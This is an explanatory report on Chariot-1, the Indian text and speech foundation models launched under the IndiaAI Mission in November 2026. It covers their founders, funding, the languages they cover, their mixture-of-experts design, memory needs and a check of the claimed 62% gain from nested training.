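# Chariot-1: who built India's November 2026 foundation models, how they work and how they compare

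## Who built Chariot-1 and what was launched

Chariot-1 is a suite of AI models for text and speech in English and several Indian languages. Chariot Artificial Intelligence Pvt. Ltd., a start-up in the Delhi area, built it with backing from the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government programme that gives selected teams computing power and funds to build AI in India. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, launched the models in New Delhi on 26 November 2026, at an event that also showcased the company's research.

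The main account of the launch is *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (IANS, 2026), a news-agency report of the ministry's official statement. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026), an article for the technology site Paktechstan, adds the venue (the Bharat Mandapam convention centre) and some technical figures that the agencies left out.

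The ministry listed two models. The Chariot-1 Large Language Model works with text, has about 11 billion parameters and comes in three sizes. Chariot-1 TTS turns text into speech in English and ten Indian languages. Chariot had already announced a third model, Chariot-1-ASR Realtime, which turns speech into text as the speaker talks. The press release, dated 22 October, appears in Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot's new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026). *India presenta modelos soberanos de IA para textos y voz* (Rodríguez Delis, 2026) describes three techniques from the launch that Chariot used in training. IndicShift is a shared alphabet for Indian scripts. Nested Training addresses the need for models of different sizes. Mixture of Vocabularies sorts the pieces of text that the model can write into 11 groups, so that the search for the next piece can be limited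 to one of them.

### Parameters, tokens and pre-training

Chariot-1's models are foundation models. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras, uses the term for models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks.

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The calculation contains a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, mostly multipliers, called parameters, which get their values in training rather than by hand. Outlook Business' *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt* gives the usual rule of thumb that more parameters make a more powerful model. The rule holds reasonably well between models of the same design and training, but badly otherwise, since a newer small model often beats an older large one.

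The parameter count is a better guide to what hardware a model needs. At two bytes per parameter, a common way to store them, Chariot's largest language model would take up about 21 gigabytes of memory, which requires a server or a good workstation. Its smallest would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which can fit on a phone. The largest is a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only some of the model's blocks. Faisal says four billion of its parameters are active at any moment.

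Before a model reads text, a program called the tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens, each of which must be an entry in a fixed list, the vocabulary. An entry may be a whole common word, part of a rarer one, a single character, or a single byte, which in Indian scripts is only a fraction of a character. Many developers build the vocabulary by byte pair encoding. They start with single bytes, find the pair of adjacent entries that occurs most often in a sample of text, merge it into a new entry, and repeat this many thousands of times. If a language is scarce in the sample, few merges come from it, so its words remain split into small pieces.

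Extra tokens require more computation, because the model does a round of calculation for each one. A 1,000-word letter becomes 1,500 tokens with a tokeniser that averages 1.5 tokens a word and 4,000 with one that averages four, so the second takes more than two and a half times as much processing. *IndicSuperTokenizer* (2025), a paper on this problem, attributes the particular difficulty of Indian languages to their many scripts and their rich morphology, meaning the number of forms a single word can take. Its tokeniser used fewer tokens per word than earlier ones, which increased throughput, the amount of text a running model processes in a given time. Chariot also promotes IndicShift on the grounds that fewer tokens mean less processing.

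Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The developer feeds in text, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the penalty is −log *p*. The penalty shrinks as *p* rises, from 4.6 at *p* = 0.01 to about 0.7 at *p* = 0.5. The training software then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts the parameter in that direction. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model has learned spelling, grammar and many facts, because all of them help predict the next token. Speech models usually go through a comparable stage on recorded audio.

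"From scratch" means that the parameters begin as random numbers. The cheaper alternative is to take a model that somebody else has pre-trained and continue training it on Indian text. This often works well, but the new model inherits choices its makers had no part in, including (usually) the tokeniser and all the text used to train the original. That is a problem for a government that wants a sovereign model, which in Indian policy means one that people in the country build and control. Chariot also uses a new alphabet and a reorganised vocabulary, which are far easier to build into a model from the start than to add later.

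The ministry says Chariot pre-trained both models from scratch in India. The launch coverage does not include a token count, a description of the training data, or the number of chips or hours used.

### What the IndiaAI Mission provides

The Indian cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (₹103.7 billion, or about $1.3 billion according to the Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, an interview with Choudhury and Tripathi, Krishnan described the programme as a catalyst and named computing capacity and AI models among its core components. He said the models matter to India as a way to ensure that its culture and languages are adequately represented.

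Computing capacity means access to GPUs, the processors developers use to train AI models. The Carnegie Endowment recorded an early procurement of 10,000 GPUs. A later government release, Digital India's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance*, reported that 12 companies were developing foundation models with 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, which is under a dollar. A team that ran 1,000 of those GPUs continuously for 30 days would use 720,000 GPU-hours and pay about ₹4.7 crore, or some $600,000 at Carnegie's exchange rate. At that price, a young company can try pre-training its own model instead of having to adapt someone else's.

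Awards to individual teams vary widely. In a document on the country's AI models, the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, listed Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, among 12 selected organisations and put its financial and computing support at about ₹246.7 crore. BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, got four times as much. In The Tribune's *India's sovereign AI BharatGen secures Rs 988.6 crore under IndiaAI Mission*, Krishnan describes the award as ₹988.6 crore over one year for models in the range of a trillion parameters. The launch coverage doesn't give Chariot's share, and these two awards differ too much to estimate it from them.

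Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, told Parliament that by July 2026 the government had identified 20 model proposals for support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The government had also sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours across 237 projects of all kinds. Vaishnaw's examples of notable models included two from Sarvam, so Chariot-1 is one of a series, and Faisal's description of it as India's first homegrown foundation models built from scratch under the Mission looks mistaken.

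### The founders

According to Faisal, Stanford alumni Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan founded Chariot in 2026. Stackforce's career profile, *Suvrat Bhooshan*, also lists Bhooshan as a co-founder from January 2026.

Bhooshan has a computer science degree from Georgia Tech and a master's from Stanford. In 2018 he volunteered for a few months on AI at the authority that runs India's national identity numbers, and from November 2018 to December 2020 he was a research engineer at FAIR, the AI research laboratory of Facebook (now Meta). In January 2021 he started Gan.ai, which government announcements write as Gan AI.

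Roychowdhary (2023), an investor in Gan.ai, recalls in *Applying Foundational AI Models* meeting Bhooshan in 2021 and backing the company, through what was then Sequoia Capital India, before anyone knew what it would sell. The first idea was dubbing, to help people publish YouTube videos in several languages. The technology was promising, but most voice studios could not adopt it without disrupting their own workforce. Within months, Gan.ai moved to personalised video. Its tool, Myna, let a marketer turn one short clip into many. For the launch of a Vivo phone, it produced a version of the cricketer Virat Kohli who greeted customers by name and directed them to a particular salesperson at their nearest shop.

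This kind of advertising is demanding for speech technology, though it may be a gimmick. The system has to pronounce the names of people and places correctly, in several languages, in a voice that listeners already know. Roychowdhary also mentions work on carrying emotion and emphasis from one spoken language to another. Gan AI was therefore already working on text-to-speech when it applied to the IndiaAI Mission with a proposal to do more of it.

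Less is on record about Sarthi. Chariot's October press release described the company as created by former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta's FAIR lab. Bhooshan came from FAIR, so Sarthi would be the one from DeepMind, but this is an inference, because that description, in the version Odisha Diary carried, does not match names to labs. A Parth Sarthi is also the first author of a 2024 paper on RAPTOR, a system that finds relevant passages in documents for a language model to use. Salman Abdullah, a Stanford researcher and co-author, includes the paper in his list of publications, which also names the Stanford linguist Christopher Manning as a co-author. The name, university and field all fit Chariot's co-founder, but they do not prove that he is the same person.

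Accounts differ slightly on where the company is based. Faisal places it in Noida. Bhooshan's profile lists him as working on site in Delhi, and *Founding Designer*, a Chariot job advertisement, also gives Delhi as the location. Noida is just across the state border from Delhi, in the same urban area. The company may have its registered office in one city and its workplace in the other, or "Delhi" may be used loosely to include Noida.

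It is unclear who funds Chariot apart from the government. The launch reports include no investor names or funding amounts. Sequoia invested early in Gan.ai, but that is a separate company, so the investment doesn't show that Sequoia also funds Chariot.

### How a company from 2026 joined the class of 2025

The ministry called Chariot one of the first four teams that the Mission selected to develop sovereign foundation models, and Chariot says the same in its job advertisement. But the government chose those four in 2025, before Chariot existed, and Chariot was not on the list.

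The Mission had received 506 proposals by 30 April 2025, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups*. It picked Sarvam on 26 April, and then Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. Upadhyay (2025) reported in *IndiaAI Names 8 Partners to Build Foundation AI Models* that eight others followed in September, including BharatGen and Tech Mahindra. "First four" refers to the companies chosen in spring, before the September group.

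Three of the four places still belong to the companies that won them. Vaishnaw named Sarvam's and Gnani's models to Parliament in July 2026, and Soket released a model as a Mission-backed start-up in early November, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026). The fourth place went to Gan AI, whose founder, Bhooshan, also co-founded Chariot. The award, or at least the standing that came with it, probably moved with him to the new company.

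This is still an inference, since neither IANS nor Chariot's advertisement mentions Gan AI and no public document describes a transfer. It is also unclear how a transfer would have happened. A change of name would be the simplest explanation, but Bhooshan's profile, which dates from about May 2026, lists the two companies separately and has him still running Gan.ai as chief executive, though it may be out of date. A new agreement with the Mission, or a spin-off that took over the existing one, would fit the evidence at least as well. The ministry's word "teams" is consistent with all three explanations, since a team can change companies.

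### Seventy billion parameters planned, eleven delivered

If Chariot inherited Gan AI's place, it presumably also inherited the plan for which Gan AI was selected. In 2025 Gan AI committed to building a 70-billion-parameter multilingual foundation model, aiming for "superhuman" text-to-speech that would surpass the world's leading systems. Outlook Business reported that Vaishnaw said at the time that the selected teams aimed to be among the best in the world in their chosen fields, and that AI was moving towards "focused, high-impact models".

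The largest Chariot-1 model with a published size has 10.7 billion parameters, about 15% of the 70 billion planned. The gap in computing work may be wider. A standard estimate is that pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses on that token. Chariot's model has four billion active parameters, so it needs roughly a seventeenth of the work per token that a 70-billion-parameter model would need if it used all its parameters on every token. Gan AI did not specify in its announced plan whether the larger model would do so.

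However, the 70 billion figure was for a speech model, and the 10.7 billion figure is for a text model. The launch coverage doesn't give a parameter count for Chariot-1 TTS, the part of the suite closest to what was promised in 2025. The suite as a whole is smaller than promised, as far as anyone has described it, but nobody outside the company can work out how large the shortfall is for speech.

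Neither the ministry nor Chariot has explained the change. Seventy billion parameters is very large for text-to-speech, where response time matters and most systems are far smaller, so the team may have decided it did not need that many. It may also have had less computing time than it hoped for. Or the plan may have changed when Chariot took on a general language model that has to fit on laptops and phones, which the 2025 announcement did not mention. At least one early backer, Roychowdhary, favoured low spending from the start, and argued in his essay that work on foundation models need not require enormous amounts of capital. Sarvam's largest model is also smaller than announced, though by much less, with 105 billion parameters instead of the planned 120 billion.

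The more serious test of the 2025 plan is whether it produced a "superhuman" model, because size was only a means to that end. A smaller model that spoke better than its foreign rivals would have kept the more important promise.

### What people can use

The launch left most practical questions open for developers who want to build on Chariot-1. Developers usually get access to a model in one of two ways. The maker can publish the weights (the file of trained parameter values) under a licence that says who may use them and for what. Or it can keep the weights and sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send in text and get a result back, normally at a price per token or per minute of audio.

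The launch reports mention no download, licence, API or price for either the language model or Chariot-1 TTS. They also do not mention a technical report for either model, in which developers normally describe a model's design, data and test results. The November coverage gives no terms for the speech-recognition model, which Chariot had presented a month earlier.

IndicShift is the exception. The ministry described it as open-source, so others should be able to inspect and reuse it, although the reports do not name a licence. A developer could use it to convert Indian text into the shared alphabet and train a new tokeniser and model on the result, but would not get any of Chariot-1's trained parameters.

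Chariot appears to have been preparing a service, or perhaps already running one on a limited basis. Its advertisement for a designer mentioned the interfaces, dashboards and "playground" that its developers use every day. A playground is a web page where people try out a model before writing software that uses it. It is unclear from the advertisement whether these developers were customers or staff.

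Chariot may never have promised to release its weights. The 2025 announcement describes Sarvam's and Soket's planned models as "open-source" but doesn't use the word for Gnani's or Gan AI's. A sovereign model in the Indian sense needs domestic builders and domestic control, and a company can provide both without releasing its model. The developer claimed faster training and better results on Indian languages, and the ministry relayed those claims. To test them, outsiders would need either the models or a detailed account of how Chariot measured training speed and performance.

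## Which Indian languages Chariot-1 covers

Chariot-1 TTS, the text-to-speech model, generates speech in English and ten Indian languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. IANS introduces the names with "including", but its list is complete because it names all ten. Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* (2026) lists the same languages.

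India Blooms' *Move over global AI giants?* (2026) gives the number of Indian languages as 11, but the correct number is 10. The writer probably included English, which the ministry counted separately.

### What the language model knows

Neither the ministry's statement nor the press coverage lists the languages in the language model's training text. The languages Faisal gives under the heading "One model, 11 languages" are the ones the speech model speaks, although the passage describes the language model.

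The ministry credited IndicShift, the shared alphabet, with better results on Indian languages and no loss in English or computer code, so Chariot must have trained and tested a model on English, code and at least a few Indian languages. The ten languages on the speech list are the likely candidates, since they include most of the Indian languages with a lot of text online. Chariot also divides the model's vocabulary into 11 groups, which could correspond to English and those ten languages, but a group could just as well hold a script or computer code.

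IndicShift can represent 12 scripts, or writing systems, according to the launch reports, which do not name them. The ten spoken languages need only nine, because Hindi and Marathi share Devanagari, so IndicShift can presumably represent three scripts that Chariot-1 TTS doesn't need.

### The ten languages and their speakers

The latest published speaker numbers are from 2011, because the government postponed the census due in 2021. They appear in the Census of India's *Language* (2018), which counts people by mother tongue. The ranks below are among all Indian languages.

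| Language | Script | Family | Speakers in 2011 (millions) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | Indo-Aryan | 528.3 | 1 |
| Bengali | Bengali | Indo-Aryan | 97.2 | 2 |
| Marathi | Devanagari | Indo-Aryan | 83.0 | 3 |
| Telugu | Telugu | Dravidian | 81.1 | 4 |
| Tamil | Tamil | Dravidian | 69.0 | 5 |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 55.5 | 6 |
| Kannada | Kannada | Dravidian | 43.7 | 8 |
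| Odia | Odia | Indo-Aryan | 37.5 | 9 |
| Malayalam | Malayalam | Dravidian | 34.8 | 10 |
| Punjabi | Gurmukhi | Indo-Aryan | 33.1 | 11 |

All nine scripts descend from the ancient Brahmi script, although the languages themselves have no common ancestor. The related scripts are used for two distinct groups of languages, according to an overview from Unicode, the body that maintains the standard for digital characters. Indo-European languages, which include the Indo-Aryan branch, are spoken in the north, and Dravidian languages in the south.

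Together the ten languages accounted for 1,063 million people in 2011, about 88% of India's population. That share depends heavily on what counts as Hindi. Census workers had to write down whatever name a person gave for their mother tongue, without judging whether it was a dialect of another language. They recorded 19,569 different names, which linguists at the census office reduced to 1,369 mother tongues. The linguists then grouped the larger ones into 121 languages.

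The Hindi group is by far the most mixed. Only 322 million of its 528 million people called their language Hindi. The other 206 million gave names such as Bhojpuri (50.6 million), Rajasthani (25.8 million), Chhattisgarhi (16.2 million) and Magahi (12.7 million). A speech model that produces standard Hindi does not produce Bhojpuri, and no launch report suggests that Chariot's model does. Without those 206 million people, the ten languages cover about 71% of the population. The practical figure is probably between 71% and the figure that includes them, since many Bhojpuri and Rajasthani speakers learn standard Hindi at school.

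### Are they the ten most spoken?

The headline of Chariot's October press release, as published by Odisha Diary, refers to the "10 most spoken Indian languages". The release was about the speech-recognition model, but Faisal reports that recognition and text-to-speech share one architecture, so the ten languages are probably the same. If they are, the phrase is slightly wrong, because the top ten should include Urdu instead of Punjabi. Urdu ranks seventh in the census with 50.8 million speakers, ahead of Kannada, Odia, Malayalam and Punjabi.

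The ranking may have changed since 2011. Between 2001 and 2011, Gujarati overtook Urdu, which had been sixth, and Marathi overtook Telugu, according to The Quint, an Indian news site. Odia, Malayalam and Punjabi may well be in a different order now, because fewer than five million speakers separated them. But Punjabi had 17.6 million fewer speakers than Urdu, a large gap to close in 15 years.

Even if "most spoken" includes people who learned a language later in life, Punjabi probably doesn't match Urdu. The figures above leave those people out because the census defines mother tongue as the language a person's mother spoke to them in childhood. To draw level, Punjabi would need 17.6 million more second-language speakers than Urdu, which seems unlikely because Punjabi is concentrated in one part of the country.

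The ranking also depends on what the census counts as Hindi. If the census office treated Bhojpuri as a separate language, it would rank eighth, just behind Urdu, and Malayalam would drop to 11th. An accurate description of Chariot's list would be "ten of the 11 largest languages in the census".

### The 12 scheduled languages left out

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists 22 languages, which the central government has a responsibility to promote. All ten of Chariot's Indian languages are on it. The other 12 are not in the speech model's list:

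| Language | Usual script in India | Speakers in 2011 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Perso-Arabic | 50.8 |
| Assamese | Bengali (with some letters of its own) | 15.3 |
| Maithili | Devanagari | 13.6 |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | 7.4 |
| Kashmiri | Perso-Arabic | 6.8 |
| Nepali | Devanagari | 2.9 |
| Sindhi | Perso-Arabic or Devanagari | 2.8 |
| Dogri | Devanagari | 2.6 |
| Konkani | Devanagari, among others | 2.3 |
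| Manipuri | Meitei Mayek or Bengali | 1.8 |
| Bodo | Devanagari | 1.5 |
| Sanskrit | Devanagari | 0.02 |

These languages have about 108 million mother-tongue speakers in India, or 9% of the population, which is more than Bengali has. Urdu speakers make up nearly half of the total.

Urdu may have been left out because of its script, though the launch coverage gives no reason. Perso-Arabic does not descend from Brahmi, and Urdu writers normally omit short vowels, so a text-to-speech system has to work out from context how to pronounce many words. The omission matters less for listening than the numbers suggest, because everyday Hindi and Urdu are so similar that an Urdu speaker would understand most of what a Hindi voice said. It matters much more for anyone who wants the model to read an Urdu newspaper aloud.

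Languages outside the Schedule account for another 3.3% of the population, and some of them are large. Bhili, spoken in western and central India, has 10.4 million speakers, and nine of the 22 scheduled languages have fewer.

### Why a script is not a language

Seven of the 12 missing languages normally use Devanagari or the Bengali script, both of which Chariot-1 already needs for Hindi, Marathi and Bengali. A shared script isn't enough to count those seven languages, which about 38 million people speak, as covered.

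A tokeniser with an entry for every Devanagari character can turn any Maithili sentence into tokens and back without error, but how well the model handles Maithili depends on the text it was trained on. For example, the word for "is" is *hai* in Hindi, *āhe* in Marathi and *achhi* in Maithili, all written in Devanagari. A model trained only on Hindi would give *hai* a high probability at the end of a sentence and *achhi* almost none, so it would write Hindi or bad Maithili.

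Speech adds another difficulty because languages that share a script can pronounce the same spelling differently. Hindi speakers read the name राम as *Rām*, while Sanskrit readers pronounce the final vowel, giving *Rāma*. A speech model trained only on Hindi recordings would apply Hindi pronunciation to other languages written in the same script.

Developers can even add support for a script without training a language model. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a tokeniser for the same nine scripts that Chariot's ten languages use. Its developers started from OpenAI's o200k_base vocabulary, cut it from about 200,000 entries to 131,072 by removing other scripts, and then swapped in common pieces of Indian words for 2,372 entries that never appeared in their text. They count 11 Indian languages as covered, Chariot's ten plus Assamese, which shares the Bengali script. That is a fair way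 to describe a tokeniser, but the same claim about a model would not show that it could write a paragraph of Assamese.

Conversely, a model can know a language and still handle it badly in an unfamiliar script. Many Indians type their own languages in Latin letters. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compared token counts in Latin and native scripts using Dakshina, a dataset in which native speakers of 12 South Asian languages retyped 10,000 pieces of Wikipedia text per language in Latin letters. With an older OpenAI tokeniser, the Latin version needed only 25% to 53% as many tokens as the original. With the tokeniser of Sarvam's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models, which Sarvam designed for Indian languages, the Latin version needed 9% to 37% more tokens in ten of the 11 Indian languages and 8% fewer in the other, Sindhi.

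Good support for Indian scripts can leave people who type Indian languages in Latin letters relatively worse off. The launch reports don't mention romanised text, and it isn't clear that an alphabet for Indian scripts would help with it.

Chariot's language model may still be of some use in the 12 missing languages, and so may cover more languages than the speech model. Related languages share many words, so a model that handles Hindi can probably handle a good deal of Maithili or Dogri. Large collections of web text also tend to contain some Urdu, Nepali and Assamese, even if the developer didn't look for them.

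### Is there data for the missing languages?

Training audio exists for some of the languages that Chariot-1 TTS does not speak. AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, has published *Indic Parler-TTS*, an open text-to-speech model that officially speaks English and 20 Indian languages. Chariot-1 TTS lacks at least ten of those 20, including Assamese, Bodo and Dogri. According to its model page, *Indic Parler-TTS* was trained on 1,806 hours of audio. That averages about 86 hours per language, and the smaller languages probably had less, but it was enough for a working model. A complete lack of recordings therefore cannot explain why Chariot stopped at ten. Chariot may have wanted more audio per language, or it may have started with the biggest markets.

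Other systems already cover more languages. The Week's *New multi lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education* (2026) reports on a tutoring bot that takes questions by text or voice in 22 Indian languages.

Good text is harder to find, even for the major languages. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1*, which announced a 2024 language model covering ten major Indian languages and English, attributes the weakness of earlier models partly to a shortage of high-quality training data. The shortage is surely worse for Bodo or Santali, which have a fraction of the speakers and far less published writing.

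Collecting new data is slow because the recordings need to come from a varied group of speakers. A model trained only on recordings of students would learn to speak like a student. Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, reports that Karya, an organisation that gathers language data, looks for speakers of different genders, ages and occupations, and sometimes for people who have moved between states, since moving changes how they talk.

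The same article quotes Chameli, who speaks a smaller language and worries that Hindi and Santali are erasing it because young people find those two much easier to use online. Santali, which Chameli considers one of the big languages, has 7.4 million speakers but is not on Chariot's list.

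## The language model and its three sizes

Chariot's language model comes in versions with 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, and the largest has about four billion active per token. These figures come only from Faisal's article, which gives no source for them. The ministry's statement, as reported by Rodríguez Delis, gives only a rounded total of 11 billion. Faisal's 10.7 billion is consistent with that total, and the figures are too specific to be guesses, so they probably came from the launch event.

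### How the router chooses experts

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and every layer updates that list in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, so that "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward step then processes each token by itself. In a typical model, the feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters.

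A mixture of experts usually leaves attention alone and replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many separate blocks, the experts. It also adds a small component, the router, which decides which experts process each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by its own parameters, which produces one score for each expert.
2. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores and drops the others.
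3. It converts the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to the weights.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token. For one token, the router produces the scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, so the layer uses experts 1 and 3. Their scores are usually converted to weights by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the sum of the two results, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. If *x* is the token's list of numbers, the output is 0.73 × *E*₁(*x*) + 0.27 × *E*₃(*x*). The layer doesn't run experts 2 and 4 for this token, but it may run them for the next. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts.

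Real models have far more experts than this. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) describes experiments with 128 experts, with the router picking eight for each token.

The word "expert" is a little misleading, because developers don't normally assign subjects or languages to experts. The router's parameters start as random numbers, like the rest of the model's. Chariot's model may have experts that mostly process Tamil, but only if that pattern emerged in training. Without correction, routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which then improve faster and receive even more. Developers usually correct this by penalising uneven use.

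The launch coverage does not give Chariot's number of experts, and it cannot be worked out from the published figures because they fit more than one reasonable design. The model has 10.7 billion parameters, of which four billion are active for each token. Every token uses the shared parameters, such as those in the attention steps, and a fraction of the expert parameters. If each token goes to one in 16 of the experts, as in the 128-expert experiments, about 3.6 billion parameters are shared and 7.1 billion are in experts. If each token goes to one in four, the split is about 1.8 billion and 8.9 billion.

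### Memory and speed

The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs. The next token could go to any expert, so a computer normally keeps all of them in memory. Fetching experts from disk on demand is possible but usually too slow for conversation.

The number of active parameters determines how much calculation each token takes. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so Chariot's largest version needs about eight billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters on every token, would need more than 21 billion.

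Abhisingh-18 published *Sutra-1.3B*, a hobby mixture-of-experts model with 1.32 billion parameters. Its weights take up 5.3 gigabytes at four bytes each, but only 0.28 billion parameters are active per token. The model generates about ten tokens a second on two ordinary processor cores, with no GPU.

Storing each of Chariot's parameters in four bits instead of the usual 16 cuts the memory to a quarter:

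| Version | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 billion | 21.4 GB | 5.4 GB | A server or workstation at 16 bits; a laptop with 16 GB of memory at 4 bits |
| 1.7 billion | 3.4 GB | 0.9 GB | A laptop at 16 bits; most recent phones at 4 bits |
| 745 million | 1.5 GB | 0.4 GB | A good phone at 16 bits; cheap phones and small embedded computers at 4 bits |

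These figures are minimums, because a model also needs working memory for the conversation so far, and that memory grows with every token. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold the largest version at 16 bits, but would have less than three gigabytes left for everything else.

Storing each parameter in four bits means rounding it to one of 16 levels, which is called quantisation. The software also stores a scale for each small group of parameters, so that the 16 levels cover the right range. One 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter, which brings the largest version to about six gigabytes and barely changes the smallest. Rounding loses some accuracy, usually more in small models than in large ones. The launch coverage doesn't mention 4-bit versions, and outsiders can't make their own unless Chariot publishes the weights.

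According to IANS, the models are meant for data centres, laptops, smartphones and edge devices (small computers close to where people use them, such as those inside cameras or kiosks). The coverage doesn't match sizes to devices, but presumably the largest model is for data centres, the middle one for laptops and the smallest for phones. Quantisation could let each run on a smaller class of device, with the largest fitting on a decent laptop and the middle one on a phone.

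The largest version would also run faster on that laptop than its size suggests. When a computer generates text for one person, the usual limit on speed is how quickly it can read parameters from memory. The four billion parameters this version uses for each token take up two gigabytes at four bits each, so a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most 50 tokens a second. With a dense model of 10.7 billion parameters, the limit would be 19. On a busy server, the model still saves arithmetic but saves less memory reading, because many users' tokens are processed together and between them use nearly all the experts.

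A mixture of experts is less attractive on phones because it saves calculation but needs extra memory, which is limited on phones. A dense design would therefore make sense for Chariot's two smaller models, though Faisal doesn't specify their design.

### One training run for three models

Chariot produces the three sizes with a method called Nested Training, which Faisal says builds all of them in a single run. The launch reports explain what the method is for but not how it works. Its name and the single run suggest that it belongs to a family of published methods in which a small model forms part of a larger one. The description below covers those published methods, and Chariot's version may differ.

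The best known is *MatFormer* (2023). *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) explains that it nests the widths of the feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block expands a token's list of numbers into a longer list and then compresses it again. Each position in the longer list, known as a hidden unit, has its own parameters. If a block has 8,000 hidden units, the smallest model might use the first 1,000, the middle one the first 3,000 and the largest all 8,000. A developer can then extract the smallest model without further training by keeping only the first 1,000 units in each block.

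Cutting up an ordinary model this way doesn't work, because ordinary training gives the units no particular order and the first 1,000 are no more useful than any others. The training penalty has to include the small models from the start. Instead of one model's average −log *p*, a nested run minimises a weighted sum of the averages for all its sizes:

*L* = *a* × *L*(small) + *b* × *L*(medium) + *c* × *L*(large)

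The developer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Parameters in the innermost part affect all three penalties, so training has to find values that suit all three models, while parameters in the outermost part affect only the last penalty.

Published methods differ in how they minimise this sum, and the choice greatly affects how much computation training needs. MatFormer picks one size at random at each training step, according to *ShellElastic* (2026). If every size is equally likely, this gives all the penalties equal weight over many steps. *Telescopic Language Models* (2026) describes a method that makes two passes per step, one through the full model and one through a part of it that ends at a random point. The ShellElastic method trains all its sizes in a single pass through the full model.

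Restricting the connections between units is one way to make a single pass serve several models. *Prefix-LM* (2026) uses a "triangular" pattern, in which the units of a small model take input from one another but not from units outside it. A pass through the largest model therefore also produces the small model's results. However, the largest model loses connections it might have used, and the paper reports lower quality than in an unrestricted model of the same size.

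How a small dense model would fit inside a mixture of experts is less obvious. It could consist of a slice of every expert, a few complete experts, only the lower layers, or the part of the network that every token uses. The last arrangement can be made to fit Chariot's numbers by assuming that one expert in four is active. With 1.7 billion shared parameters and nine billion in experts, the model would then have 10.7 billion parameters in total and 3.95 billion active. This is weak evidence for the arrangement, because the fraction was chosen to make the numbers work.

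### Does the 62% figure add up?

The ministry's statement and Free Press Journal both report a 62% improvement in training speed over training the three sizes separately. Neither says how Chariot measured it.

A rough check is possible with the published sizes. It needs four assumptions: the cost of training on a token is proportional to the active parameters, the two smaller models are dense, every model trains on the same number of tokens, and nesting adds no work of its own. Counting one unit for every billion active parameters, three separate runs cost 4 + 1.7 + 0.745 = 6.4 units per token. A nested run costs between 4 and 6.4, depending on how it trains the smaller models:

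| Training method | Units per token | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate runs | 6.4 | (baseline) |
| Nested, with a separate pass for every size at each step | 6.4 | None |
| Nested, with a full pass and one random smaller pass | 5.2 | 23% |
| Nested, with one full pass that serves all sizes | 4.0 | 61% |

The reported 62% is very close to the result for a single pass. The small difference could be due to rounding, since 62% corresponds to 3.94 billion active parameters, which a journalist would round to four billion. This suggests that the smaller models are dense and that Chariot trains all three sizes in one pass, or close to it.

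MatFormer's method, which trains one randomly chosen size at each step, doesn't fit into the table because each size would train on only a third of the text. It would average only 2.1 units per token, but training every size on all the text would take three times as many steps, which would cancel the saving.

The match is also a little suspicious, because 61% is the ceiling on these assumptions and real nested runs have overheads. For example, each size has to turn its own results into probabilities for the next token, which takes extra computation even in a single pass. Chariot may have calculated the 62% from parameter counts, much as the table does, rather than timing actual runs. Or it may have timed them and found that overheads in the nested run happened to cancel out inefficiencies in the separate ones. Chariot could clarify this in a technical report.

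A 62% gain in speed cuts training time by about 38%, because a run that goes 1.62 times as fast takes 1 ÷ 1.62 = 0.62 of the time. (Chariot's separate figure of 38% faster training, from dividing the vocabulary, is unrelated.) Nesting could not have cut the time by 62% on the same assumptions, because that would leave 2.4 units per token for all three models, and the largest alone needs four.

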